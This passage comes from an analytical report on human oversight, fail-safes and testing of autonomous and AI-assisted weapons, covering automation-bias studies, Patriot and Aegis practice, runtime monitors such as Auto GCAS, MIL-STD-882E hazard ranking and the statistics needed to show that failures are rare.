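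Human advisers may sway people as much as machines do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48.8 per cent of the cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 47.6 per cent of those with a human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when they received the opposite advice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured influence rather than error. But it suggests that a second officer who simply repeats a machine's wrong label could be as persuasive as the machine.

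### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify aircraft and missiles automatically. Each can either recommend targets for a person to engage or engage them by itself while a person stands ready to stop the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue in the CSET brief that the two services nevertheless taught their crews opposite habits.

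Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. Training relied on rote drills. As a result, the brief argues, a crew could have the authority to approve engagements and still leave the decision to the machine.

The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each radar track, and they could do so by hand even while Aegis was in an automatic mode. Crews could also automate a single step, such as having Aegis query every aircraft in a chosen area while people still assigned the labels. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that identification equipment might malfunction, but it also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

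The official inquiry into the Vincennes found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and that the crew misreported the system's data rather than distrusting it. The inquiry therefore does not support the brief's claim that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, or its treatment of the incident as a case of bias against automation.

The comparison shows that the same functions can leave people with very different amounts of work, but it doesn't show which approach is safer. The Army had to stop ballistic missiles, while the Navy mostly had to stop aircraft and slower missiles, so their habits may differ partly because they had different amounts of time to act.

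### Displays, training and workload

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's interface to give clear feedback on the system's status and to make clear which actions the operator will perform and which the system will. An interface that did this well might have warned the Patriot officer that "ready" would lead straight to a launch. The Department of Defense does not specifically require a display to show the recogniser's confidence in its label or the evidence against that label.

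A better display for the battery crew that shot down the Tornado might have put three facts beside the missile symbol: the identification equipment had received no reply, the battery had not loaded one set of codes, and friendly aircraft were returning along that route. The crew would then have known that the missing reply was weak evidence of a threat. A confidence score could also help if it is well calibrated for the place where the weapon is operating.

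The West Point study offers a little evidence that trained people use such information. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. However, the description was false, since both kinds of adviser were right equally often. The result therefore also shows how a misleading confidence score could make a careful operator perform worse.

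Showing operators contrary evidence can also have drawbacks. In three experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that always showing a second opinion made people rely less on an AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Letting people decide when to ask for one sometimes avoided the extra distrust. Too many warnings can keep operators from recognising the problem. The CSET brief describes how the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, faced so many alerts that they failed to recognise a stall.

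Another option is to leave out the recommendation. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport for a diverted flight. Six of the eight who saw an AI recommendation picked the system's preferred airport without considering the traffic there, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. Two other designs for AI support led to four and three such choices. Groups of eight are too small to rank the designs, but the result is a reason to test displays that help operators examine the evidence before showing them an answer. Such displays take time to use, so they suit planning a strike better than stopping a salvo of missiles.

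Operators of an accurate machine get little practice in catching its mistakes. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an operator who reviews 50 cases a day will see an error about every 20 days. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite in their cadet study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Instructors could therefore plant wrong advice in simulated missions, perhaps in one case in 20, and tell operators afterwards which errors they missed.

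Feedback is essential when operators practise on wrong labels, because without correction they could learn to see trucks as missile launchers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Instructors should also check how often trainees reject good advice, because a course full of bad advice could teach them to ignore the machine altogether.

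**Systems per operator.** Armed forces would like one person to supervise many drones, and it is tempting to express the limit as a fixed ratio. The workload depends more on how often the drones need a decision. Suppose each drone requests one every five minutes and the operator needs 30 seconds to make it. Ten drones would occupy him completely. Eight would keep him busy 80 per cent of the time, which sounds manageable, but requests do not arrive at even intervals. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and variable decision times, the average wait before he looks at a request is

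W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average decision time and ρ is the share of his time that the work takes up. With eight drones the wait is 30 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 120 seconds. With five it is 30 seconds. Drones that all reach the same enemy column together would produce longer waits than the model predicts.

Software could also sort the tracks so that the operator reviews only the uncertain ones. If six of the eight incoming tracks were moving far faster than any aircraft, he could spend his 40 seconds on the other two, 20 on each. As with any form of abstention, though, he would not review the tracks that the software misclassified with high confidence.

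### Measuring whether review changes outcomes

An operator can approve every strike without checking any of them, so a log of approvals does not prove that anyone checked. Research on AI advice uses more informative measures. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and how often their final answer is right when they and the AI first disagreed. Both measures would suit a weapon trial. They require the operator to record a judgement before seeing the machine's, which is practical in a trial even if it is too slow for combat.

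Testers should also compare the team's accuracy with that of each member alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares joint decisions with those of the human alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. In the drone experiment, the participants alone were right 72 per cent of the time and the robot, which answered at random, 50 per cent. Together they were right about 63 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation from Holbrook and colleagues' figures, so the team was more accurate than the robot, but working with the robot made the participants less accurate.

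For weapons, testers need to measure two rates: the share of false alarms that operators stop and the share of real targets that they stop by mistake. The drone described earlier flags 99 real targets and 99 other objects. An operator who stops 60 of the false alarms and 10 of the real targets cuts the share of wrong engagements from 50 per cent to about 30. An operator who vetoes 60 per cent of all attacks at random also prevents about 60 wrong ones, but half of the remaining attacks will still be wrong because he stops real targets at the same rate.

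### Does a human in the loop make a weapon safe?

Requiring human approval does not always prevent unintended engagements. People approved the Patriot shot that destroyed the Tornado. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, calls a person who only approves a machine's actions a "design failure", because attention drifts when there is almost nothing to do and skills fade with disuse. This claim is argued rather than measured, but it fits the Patriot history.

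Some critics go further and suspect that people add more errors than they remove. Whether they do depends on how accurate the machine already is. Let p be the share of flagged objects that are real targets, c the share of false alarms that the operator stops, and w the share of real targets that he stops by mistake. If a wrong engagement is K times as bad as a missed target, his review does more good than harm when

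c / w > p / (K(1 − p))

The left side measures how selective the operator is. An operator who stopped attacks at random would score 1. The table gives the score the operator would need to exceed.

| Flagged objects that are real targets | Both errors equally bad | Wrong engagement 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 99 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 50 |

If the required score is below 1, even random vetoes would help, so the commander would do better not to use the weapon. The other figures show why accurate machines are hard to supervise. Participants in the drone experiment rejected roughly 34 per cent of the robot's wrong answers and 9 per cent of its right ones, which gives a score of about 4. If operators did no better with a weapon whose targets were 99 per cent correct, their review would do slightly more harm than good, even with wrong engagements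 weighted 20 to 1. Trained operators with better evidence might score much higher, and measuring their score would be one of the more useful parts of a weapon trial.

All the harm in this calculation comes from missed targets. An operator who can only veto attacks cannot cause an unintended engagement, although his veto may let through a missile that kills people on his own side. The crew of the Vincennes could cause an unintended engagement because they could also start an attack. The claim that people add errors is therefore a much stronger argument against letting them override a machine's decision to hold fire than against letting them stop a shot.

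### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine could eventually move operators from approving attacks to watching them. According to Bloomberg, the unreleased document describes today's systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", but it raises the prospect of AI initiating actions while humans monitor. It also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

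A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine looks ahead. But the change would matter, because if AI initiates an attack and the monitor can only veto it, the attack goes ahead when the monitor runs out of time. The monitor is also more exposed to errors of omission. In the same document, the Pentagon cautions forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

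Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could also help reviewers. For example, software could compare each proposed target with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. That would give reviewers the outside evidence they need to catch an outdated entry in the military's own records, like the one that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab.

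## Fail-safes that work without the operator

A jammed radio link, a salvo of missiles or an operator's death can leave a weapon to act alone, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do. Most dangerous machines can default to a safe state, as when a lift stops between floors or a train brakes. A weapon has no state that is safe for everyone, because holding fire protects bystanders but may leave a ship undefended against a real missile.

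### Opposite defaults for a gun and a drone

Suppose a ship's automatic gun detects something approaching and the crew does not respond. Let q be the probability that the object is a missile, L the number of people who will die if a missile gets through, and M the number who will die if the gun shoots down an aircraft instead. If the gun always hits, firing costs fewer lives on average when

q > M / (L + M)

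If a missile would kill 50 sailors and the only aircraft nearby are two-seat jets, the gun should fire once q, the probability that the contact is a missile, exceeds 4 per cent. Under an airline route, with 290 people on each aircraft, q would have to exceed 85 per cent. The same gun therefore needs different defaults in different waters, and somebody has to change the setting when the ship moves between them.

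For a loitering munition that targets parked trucks, L is usually close to zero, so its default should be to hold fire. But its battery will eventually run out while it is still carrying a warhead, so its designers also have to choose where and how it comes down.

In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum concerns approvals and does not change the rules for using these weapons.

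### Limits on place, time and target

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that exceeds the time or area its commander intended has to break off or get operator input. If it has lost its link, it has to break off. To enforce such limits, software compares the weapon's position, its clock and the target's measured properties with values the operator loaded before launch. If any of these is outside the permitted values, the software blocks the attack or turns the weapon back.

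An area limit has to act before the weapon reaches the boundary. A drone flying at 40 metres a second that can turn with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared has a turning radius of 40²/10, or 160 metres. If it is heading straight for the boundary, it must start turning at least 160 metres inside, plus an allowance for wind and errors in its estimated position. In its final dive, the drone also can no longer pull out below a certain height.

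Area limits fail when a false satellite signal gives the drone the wrong position, or when the operator enters the wrong coordinates. Inertial navigation, which works out position from the drone's own accelerations, doesn't depend on radio signals, but its error grows with time. Software can compare the satellite and inertial positions and break off the attack if they differ greatly.

Time limits matter because an area that was empty of civilians when a commander approved the attack may not stay empty. If a road through it carries 30 vehicles an hour, a drone that searches for ten minutes will meet about five vehicles that nobody considered beforehand, and one that searches for an hour will meet about 30. A short limit doesn't protect civilians who were there from the start.

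Some limits on targets need no learned recogniser. A gun that fires only at objects faster than 400 metres a second can't shoot down an airliner, which flies at about 250, but it also can't stop the many cruise missiles that fly no faster. Limits that exist only as procedures are easy to break. In 1996 the Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range. Software with access to the aircraft's position could have blocked the shot.

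### Lost links and self-destruction

A weapon usually detects a lost link by counting the seconds since the last valid message. Once that count passes a set limit, the weapon can continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, circle while it tries to reconnect, fly home or disarm itself. A weapon that continues can no longer receive an order to abort, but an enemy can use radio jamming to defeat one that flies home or disarms itself.

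Armies under heavy jamming have a strong reason to let their weapons continue after losing contact with the operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal, according to Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as able to find and attack targets without an operator. Some analysts called the Turkish Kargu-2 fully autonomous after a United Nations report described its possible use in Libya without a data link, but its manufacturer rejects that description.

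The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle not choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits this explicit requirement, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit. A revised directive could restore the requirement to give testers a specific behaviour to check.

Self-destruction is meant to keep an unused weapon from remaining dangerous. A timer, a low battery or a missed target can trigger it, and the warhead then explodes in the air or makes itself inert. A warhead that detonates at the wrong moment may kill the people the fail-safe was meant to protect, and a mechanism that doesn't work leaves an unexploded bomb on the ground. Tests can greatly understate how often these mechanisms fail. The Israeli M85 bomblet carried a self-destruct device, and armies expected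 fewer than 1 per cent to be left unexploded, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid found failure rates of up to about 10 per cent.

### Arming conditions borrowed from fuzes

Fuze designers have long had to make explosives that are safe to handle and still explode when needed. The Pentagon's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to keep the fuze from arming and each released by a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing typically releases one lock and the shell's spin releases another. A shell that falls off a truck gets a shock but doesn't spin, so the second lock keeps it from arming. The standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of the fuze arming before anyone starts the arming sequence.

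A drone could use the same principle. One lock might open only after the acceleration of launch, a second only after sustained airspeed, and a third only when the navigation system places the drone inside its permitted area. The locks should have separate sensors and circuits, because if a single computer reads all the sensors, one coding error can open every lock.

Fuze conditions show that someone has launched the weapon, but not what it will hit. The Patriot missile that destroyed the Tornado presumably armed as its designers intended. Designers can partly address this problem by adding a condition that depends on the target. The TOW 2B, an American anti-tank missile that flies over its target, uses a laser and a magnetic sensor to decide when to detonate. A magnetic check could stop a weapon from attacking a group of people, though it might still allow an attack on a tractor or an abandoned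 tank.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a complex controller while it operates and overrides it if the controller is about to break a rule. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as having a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor, a switch and a simpler backup controller. Engineers verify the last three. When the monitor predicts a violation, it switches control to the backup.

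The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets. It compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It works even if the pilot is unconscious, which matters because hard turns can make pilots black out. The US Air Force began putting it on F-16s in 2014, and by 2019 Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, credited it with saving at least seven pilots. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The paper also lists recognising and coping with its own failures among the system's main safety principles. This is essential because a faulty altitude reading could cause the system to fly a jet into danger.

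A sudden switch can ruin a manoeuvre that was only slightly too risky. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor called Guardrails. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a backup manoeuvre, and a safety function h that is positive when the aircraft is within its limits and negative when it is outside them. At each moment, Guardrails does the following:

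- It simulates what would happen over the next T seconds if the backup manoeuvre began now.
- It finds the lowest value of h during that simulated recovery.
- It checks whether the aircraft ends the recovery in a condition it can hold safely, such as level flight, and takes the smaller of the two results as its safety margin.
- It blends the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

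Suppose the altitude floor is 1,000 metres and h is the height above it. If the simulated recovery bottoms out at 1,040 metres and ends in stable flight with room to spare, the margin is 40 metres. The weight on the backup, λ, runs from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. The proof that the aircraft will stay within its limits assumes the model is accurate, and a jet with a damaged wing may not recover as the simulation predicts.

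The researchers and the Air Force Test Pilot School tested the Guardrails monitor on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. They ran 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, location and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within these limits in every scenario, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method works on a real jet, but 14 scenarios are too few to show that failures are rare, and the monitor was supervising a human pilot rather than an AI.

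DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, addressed machines with learned components. In one project, a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position as it taxied along a runway, and separate monitors checked whether the estimate was safe to use. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) reported in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this arrangement kept the aircraft safe in a demonstration even when the network was defective. However, an aircraft on the ground can stop, which gives it a safe state that a weapon usually lacks.

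It can be hard to prove that a backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need for this proof by checking the backup's plans during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the system carries out the last plan that passed. One of the paper's examples uses imperfect neural networks to keep groups of F-16s from colliding.

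### Why the ground is easier to avoid than a civilian

Engineers can define "do not hit the ground" using quantities that instruments measure. They have maps of the terrain, the jet measures its altitude, and h can be the distance between the jet and the terrain. The rule covers all ground, so the monitor doesn't need rules for which hills to avoid. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds.

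No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. A monitor for "do not hit a civilian" would need h to depend on a recogniser's output, which is what the monitor is supposed to check. A second recogniser could help, but it would also lack a verified definition of a civilian. A person's status can also change in a second without any change in position, as in the case of the soldier trying to surrender.

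Driverless cars are closer to the Auto GCAS case because a car should avoid almost any solid object. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier design that is intended to provide verifiable collision avoidance even when the main obstacle detector fails. The paper also cites the official investigation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. A monitor that braked for any large object in the car's path would not have needed to classify her. A weapon can't use that rule because it is meant to hit some objects and not others.

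Monitors can still enforce simpler rules that protect civilians. A monitor could keep the weapon out of a circle around each hospital on a map, or break off an attack on a vehicle if it detects any person within 50 metres of it. The second rule needs a detector that can find people, but the detector doesn't have to tell civilians from soldiers. It may miss people under trees or inside buildings. The rule would also make the weapon useless against vehicles with troops around them, so commanders might accept it only for some missions.

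### When safeguards fail together

Designers often combine several barriers, such as an area limit and a runtime monitor. If each of these two misses 1 dangerous error in 100 and their misses are independent, 1 dangerous error in 10,000 will get past both.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's misses come from a shared cause that disables both, which engineers call common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time. Each barrier's other misses occur 0.009 of the time and coincide by chance 0.009² = 0.000081 of the time. Both barriers therefore miss together 0.001081 of the time, or about 1 in 930, which is nearly eleven times the rate for independent barriers.

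Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would improve the rate only to about 1 in 1,000. Keeping two barriers but halving the share of misses with a common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, would improve it to about 1 in 1,700. Designers who have two decent barriers should therefore usually look for causes of failure that the two share before adding another.

Fail-safes may fail together because they share a power supply, a map, a clock or a programmer's mistaken assumption. Satellite navigation is an obvious example for drones, because a single false position can defeat the area limit, satisfy an arming condition and send the drone home to the wrong place. An enemy will look for such weaknesses, so a failure that is rare in peacetime tests could become common in war.

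### How MIL-STD-882E ranks hazards

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list each hazard and rate its severity as catastrophic (which includes any death), critical, marginal or negligible. They then rate its probability over the life of an item as frequent, probable, occasional, remote or improbable, with a further level for eliminated hazards. The two ratings together give a risk of high, serious, medium or low. The standard, like the directive, leaves the final judgement to a person, defining acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation.

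The standard treats software differently because reliability figures for software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", according to a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has over the hazard. That rating and the hazard's severity determine how thoroughly they must examine the software. The table shows the level of examination required for a hazard that could kill someone.

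| Software control category | What the software can do | Minimum examination |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Cause the hazard with no chance for anything to detect and stop it | Requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Cause the hazard, but with time for an independent safeguard to act | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issue a command that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety tests |
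| Influential | Give an operator information that needs no action to prevent an accident | Requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | None |

The safety standard defines "autonomous" differently from Directive 3000.09. A missile-defence gun that picks its own targets may be autonomous under the directive but semi-autonomous under the standard if a separate device has time to stop it.

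Learned components fit this scheme badly. The strictest category requires an analysis of the code, but a neural network's code may be a short program that multiplies numbers. The network's mistakes come from millions of learned values and the images that produced them, so engineers could review every line and still not know whether it will mistake a bus for a tank. Nobody can write complete requirements for it either, because they would have to define what a tank looks like from every angle.

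Engineers might also put a recogniser that only recommends targets in too low a category, and so examine its software less thoroughly, because they count the person who approves each strike as an independent safeguard. But an operator is hardly independent of the recogniser if they defer as often as the participants did in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment.

A cautious practice that suits learned components better is to assume that the software will fail and rely only on the other barriers. According to a briefing from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, analysts who trace how failures combine typically do this by setting the probability of software failure to 1. With the recogniser assumed to fail, the two barriers above would let an error through once in 10,000 munitions if they were independent, or once in about 930 with the shared cause. In the standard's example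 scale, "remote" runs from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million, so the shared cause would move a fatal hazard from remote to occasional, and its risk from serious to high. A more senior official has to accept a high risk, so an analyst who wrongly assumed independence would send the decision to someone too junior.

The Pentagon issued a first change to the standard in September 2023 to cover civilian harm, according to a later NDIA briefing. A joint working group is to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian ones, according to the same briefing. A replacement could also require engineers to examine training data and operating conditions.

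### Several safe weapons, one unsafe group

On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired missiles at the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. The automatic Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt. Both systems did what they were designed to do, since chaff is meant to look like a target, so testing either one alone might not have revealed the problem.

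Fail-safes can interact in the same way. Suppose an enemy jams a group of drones, and each responds to the lost link by flying home. The base's air-defence guns detect many small aircraft approaching, none of which answers identification queries because the jamming blocks the replies. If the guns are in automatic mode, they may shoot down the drones or hit a friendly helicopter among them. Flying home and firing at a silent swarm may each be reasonable defaults, but the designers of the drones and the guns would have to choose them together.

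Sharing data can also turn one weapon's error into a group's error. Suppose ten drones each have an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, and when that happens, usually only one drone would attack. If every drone accepts any label another reports, all ten would attack. Requiring three drones to agree would cut the chance of an attack to about 1 in 9,000, but only if their errors were independent, and ten copies of one recogniser looking at the same ambulance will often make the same mistake.

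Weapons on opposing sides may also interact. If two opposing patrol boats each return fire automatically, one false detection could start a battle that neither commander ordered. Engineers can't test for this directly because they don't have the enemy's software, so they need limits that work whatever the other side does. For example, a separate device could cap the number of shots a group of weapons may fire before a person has to renew its permission. The cap would have to be much higher for missile defence than for a group of drones hunting trucks.

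MIL-STD-882E includes a task for analysing hazards that arise when separate systems work together. However, if a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only its definitions and general requirements are mandatory, so a developer may never have to do that analysis. The September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons could widen this gap. According to ExecutiveGov, it bars the services from reviewing a system's safety twice for the same use, except after a significant change that brings a new danger. Placing an approved gun beside a new kind of drone could count as such a change, but someone would have to recognise that before the two began operating together.

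## Showing that failures are rare enough

The fail-safe calculations above assumed failure rates, such as 1 in 100 for each barrier. For a real weapon, testers have to measure the rates, and the rarer a failure is, the more trials they need.

### How many trials a claim needs

Let p be the share of engagements in which a weapon attacks the wrong target. If trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no errors can rule out any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p they can't rule out is

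1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can claim a rate below about 1 in 100. To claim less than 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 clean trials, which take five months at 20 trials a day. To claim less than 1 in 10,000, they need 29,956, which take about four years. Testing already accounts for 15 per cent of development costs for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites.

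The limit means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the weapon is good enough. Good weapons can also fail the test, as the table shows for a claim of less than 1 in 1,000.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
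|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |

A weapon with half the failure rate that the standard allows would still fail the shortest test more than three times in four. To pass reliably, a developer has to build a weapon much better than the standard requires or pay for a longer test.

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 2,995 error-free trials but extend the test to 4,740 if they see one error, a weapon with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. If engineers fix whatever caused the error, they have changed the weapon, so strictly the count should start again.

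Testers also need to be careful about what they count as a trial. The drone described earlier was allowed only one false alarm per 9,900 non-targets, and testers would need about 29,700 encounters with non-targets without a false alarm to demonstrate that. One flight over a busy area might pass 100 non-targets, but these aren't 100 independent trials. They share the same light, weather and camera, so the drone tends to get them right or wrong together.

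By a standard approximation from survey statistics, m observations from one flight count as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between them. With 100 objects per flight and an r of 0.1, each flight counts as about nine independent observations. Three hundred such flights, past 30,000 objects in total, would count as only about 2,750 independent encounters, which supports a claimed failure rate of roughly 1 in 900.

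*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. When errors depend on each other, testers can badly underestimate the uncertainty in their estimate of the average error rate, even if the estimate itself is sound. The paper doesn't cover conventional target recognisers, but the same statistics apply to them.

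Testers must also decide what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that militaries should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A trial that starts when an operator gives the drone a target can't reveal an error that other software made in choosing that target.

### Trials that don't resemble combat

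The most important assumption is that the trials resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used in war. A weapon might attack the wrong target once in 10,000 engagements on bare ground and once in 100 in snow. If only 2 per cent of the trials take place in snow, it has about a 41 per cent chance of completing all 2,995 trials without an error. In a winter campaign with half its engagements in snow, its error rate would be about 1 in 200. The test statistics would be correct only for the mix of conditions in the trials.

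Testers can correct for this if they know the mix of conditions in advance and have enough trials in each one. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 separately in each of ten conditions, they would need a total of 29,950 trials without a failure. They also can't draw a random sample of future enemy tactics, so the formula doesn't limit the failure rate against an opponent who looks for the weapon's worst case.

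### Getting more from fewer live trials

A designed experiment varies several conditions at once. Seven conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and snow or bare ground, make 128 combinations. Testing a well-chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate each condition's separate effect, provided that no three conditions interact. This works best for something testers can measure on every run, such as the distance at which the drone recognises a tank. Sixteen runs are very unlikely to include a 1-in-1,000 error, so testers can use the experiment to decide where to look for errors, but not to estimate how often they happen.

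Testers can also try to cover the operating conditions systematically. Ten conditions with four settings each make more than a million combinations, but a few dozen trials can include every pair of settings. These trials catch many software faults, because faults often appear when two particular settings coincide. They can miss a fault that requires three particular settings, and they can't cover a condition that nobody listed.

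Categories can also hide differences. In an example from Richard and colleagues, a planning agent proposes moving a maintenance unit. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "reassign a unit" might test only the harmless one.

Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 trials, but the results are reliable only if the simulator matches the real world, so testers have to run some of the same scenarios live and compare. If they compare 100 live flights with 100 matching simulations and see no error in the air that the simulator missed, then by the same formula it could still miss an error on up to 3 per cent of flights. That limit is far too high to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, however many simulations they run.

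If the simulator predicts the recogniser's scores, the drone's path and the distance of first detection as well as the final outcome, 100 flights can reveal many small disagreements with its predictions. But agreement on ordinary flights doesn't show that the simulator predicts rare ones correctly. CNAS also cautions that technical measures of a system may not reflect its operational performance.

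Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, warns in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that relying only on simulation could lead to "catastrophic oversights". Cummings argues that real-world tests exposed hidden faults in self-driving cars, and wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI.

Rare-event sampling makes simulation more efficient by concentrating on dangerous scenes. Suppose one mission in 1,000 includes a tractor half hidden by smoke, and the drone attacks it in 10 per cent of those missions. These scenes then add 1 in 10,000 to the error rate, so ordinary simulation would need 10,000 missions, on average, to produce one such error. If testers simulate only the smoke scene, 1,000 runs will produce about 100 errors, and they can multiply the 10 per cent by the scene's frequency to estimate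 how much it adds to the overall error rate. This estimate will be wrong if the frequency is wrong. If the scene actually occurs in one mission in 100, it adds 1 in 1,000. The estimate also leaves out any dangerous scene that nobody thought to simulate.

For small pieces of software, engineers can replace trials with proof. They write the program and the rule it must follow in mathematical form, then prove that no input can make the program break the rule. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, describes this as a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also says that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

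Engineers could probably prove that a drone's firing circuit stays locked whenever its recorded position is outside the permitted area, but the proof would not show that the recorded position was correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) addresses this by adding a model of the world to the proof, so that the guarantee covers the effects of the system's actions. The paper acknowledges that formal proofs are often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs. To apply this approach to a weapon, engineers would also need a mathematical model of the battlefield and a definition of a civilian.

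A safety case states a claim, brings these kinds of evidence together and explains why they support the claim. For the drone, engineers might claim that it attacks a non-target less than once in 10,000 missions within a stated area and season. They could offer a proof of the area limit, simulated missions and several hundred live flights. They would have to explain why the simulator is accurate enough and why the flights represent the intended use.

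The argument is usually the weakest part of a safety case. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found that these practices rely on eight assumptions that AI agents undermine, such as the assumption that a system behaves the same way on repeated trials. They conclude that broad claims about AI agents lack support, but that narrower claims could still hold if testing methods mature.

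Even a small doubt about the argument for a low failure rate can outweigh the evidence. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an argument for a rate of 1 in 10,000 rests on a mistake, and the true rate would then be 1 in 100, the expected rate is about 1 in 1,700. More trials of the same kind would do little to change that estimate, because they wouldn't test the mistaken assumption. The money might be better spent on a separate team that tries to refute the argument.

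### AI Quantified

DARPA is paying for research on whether mathematics can reduce this dependence on trials. In DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals, the agency set out the hypothesis that mathematical methods, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. The programme has two 18-month phases, with January 2025 as the planned start, and studies three levels:

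- specific problems, where researchers use some test results to predict others;
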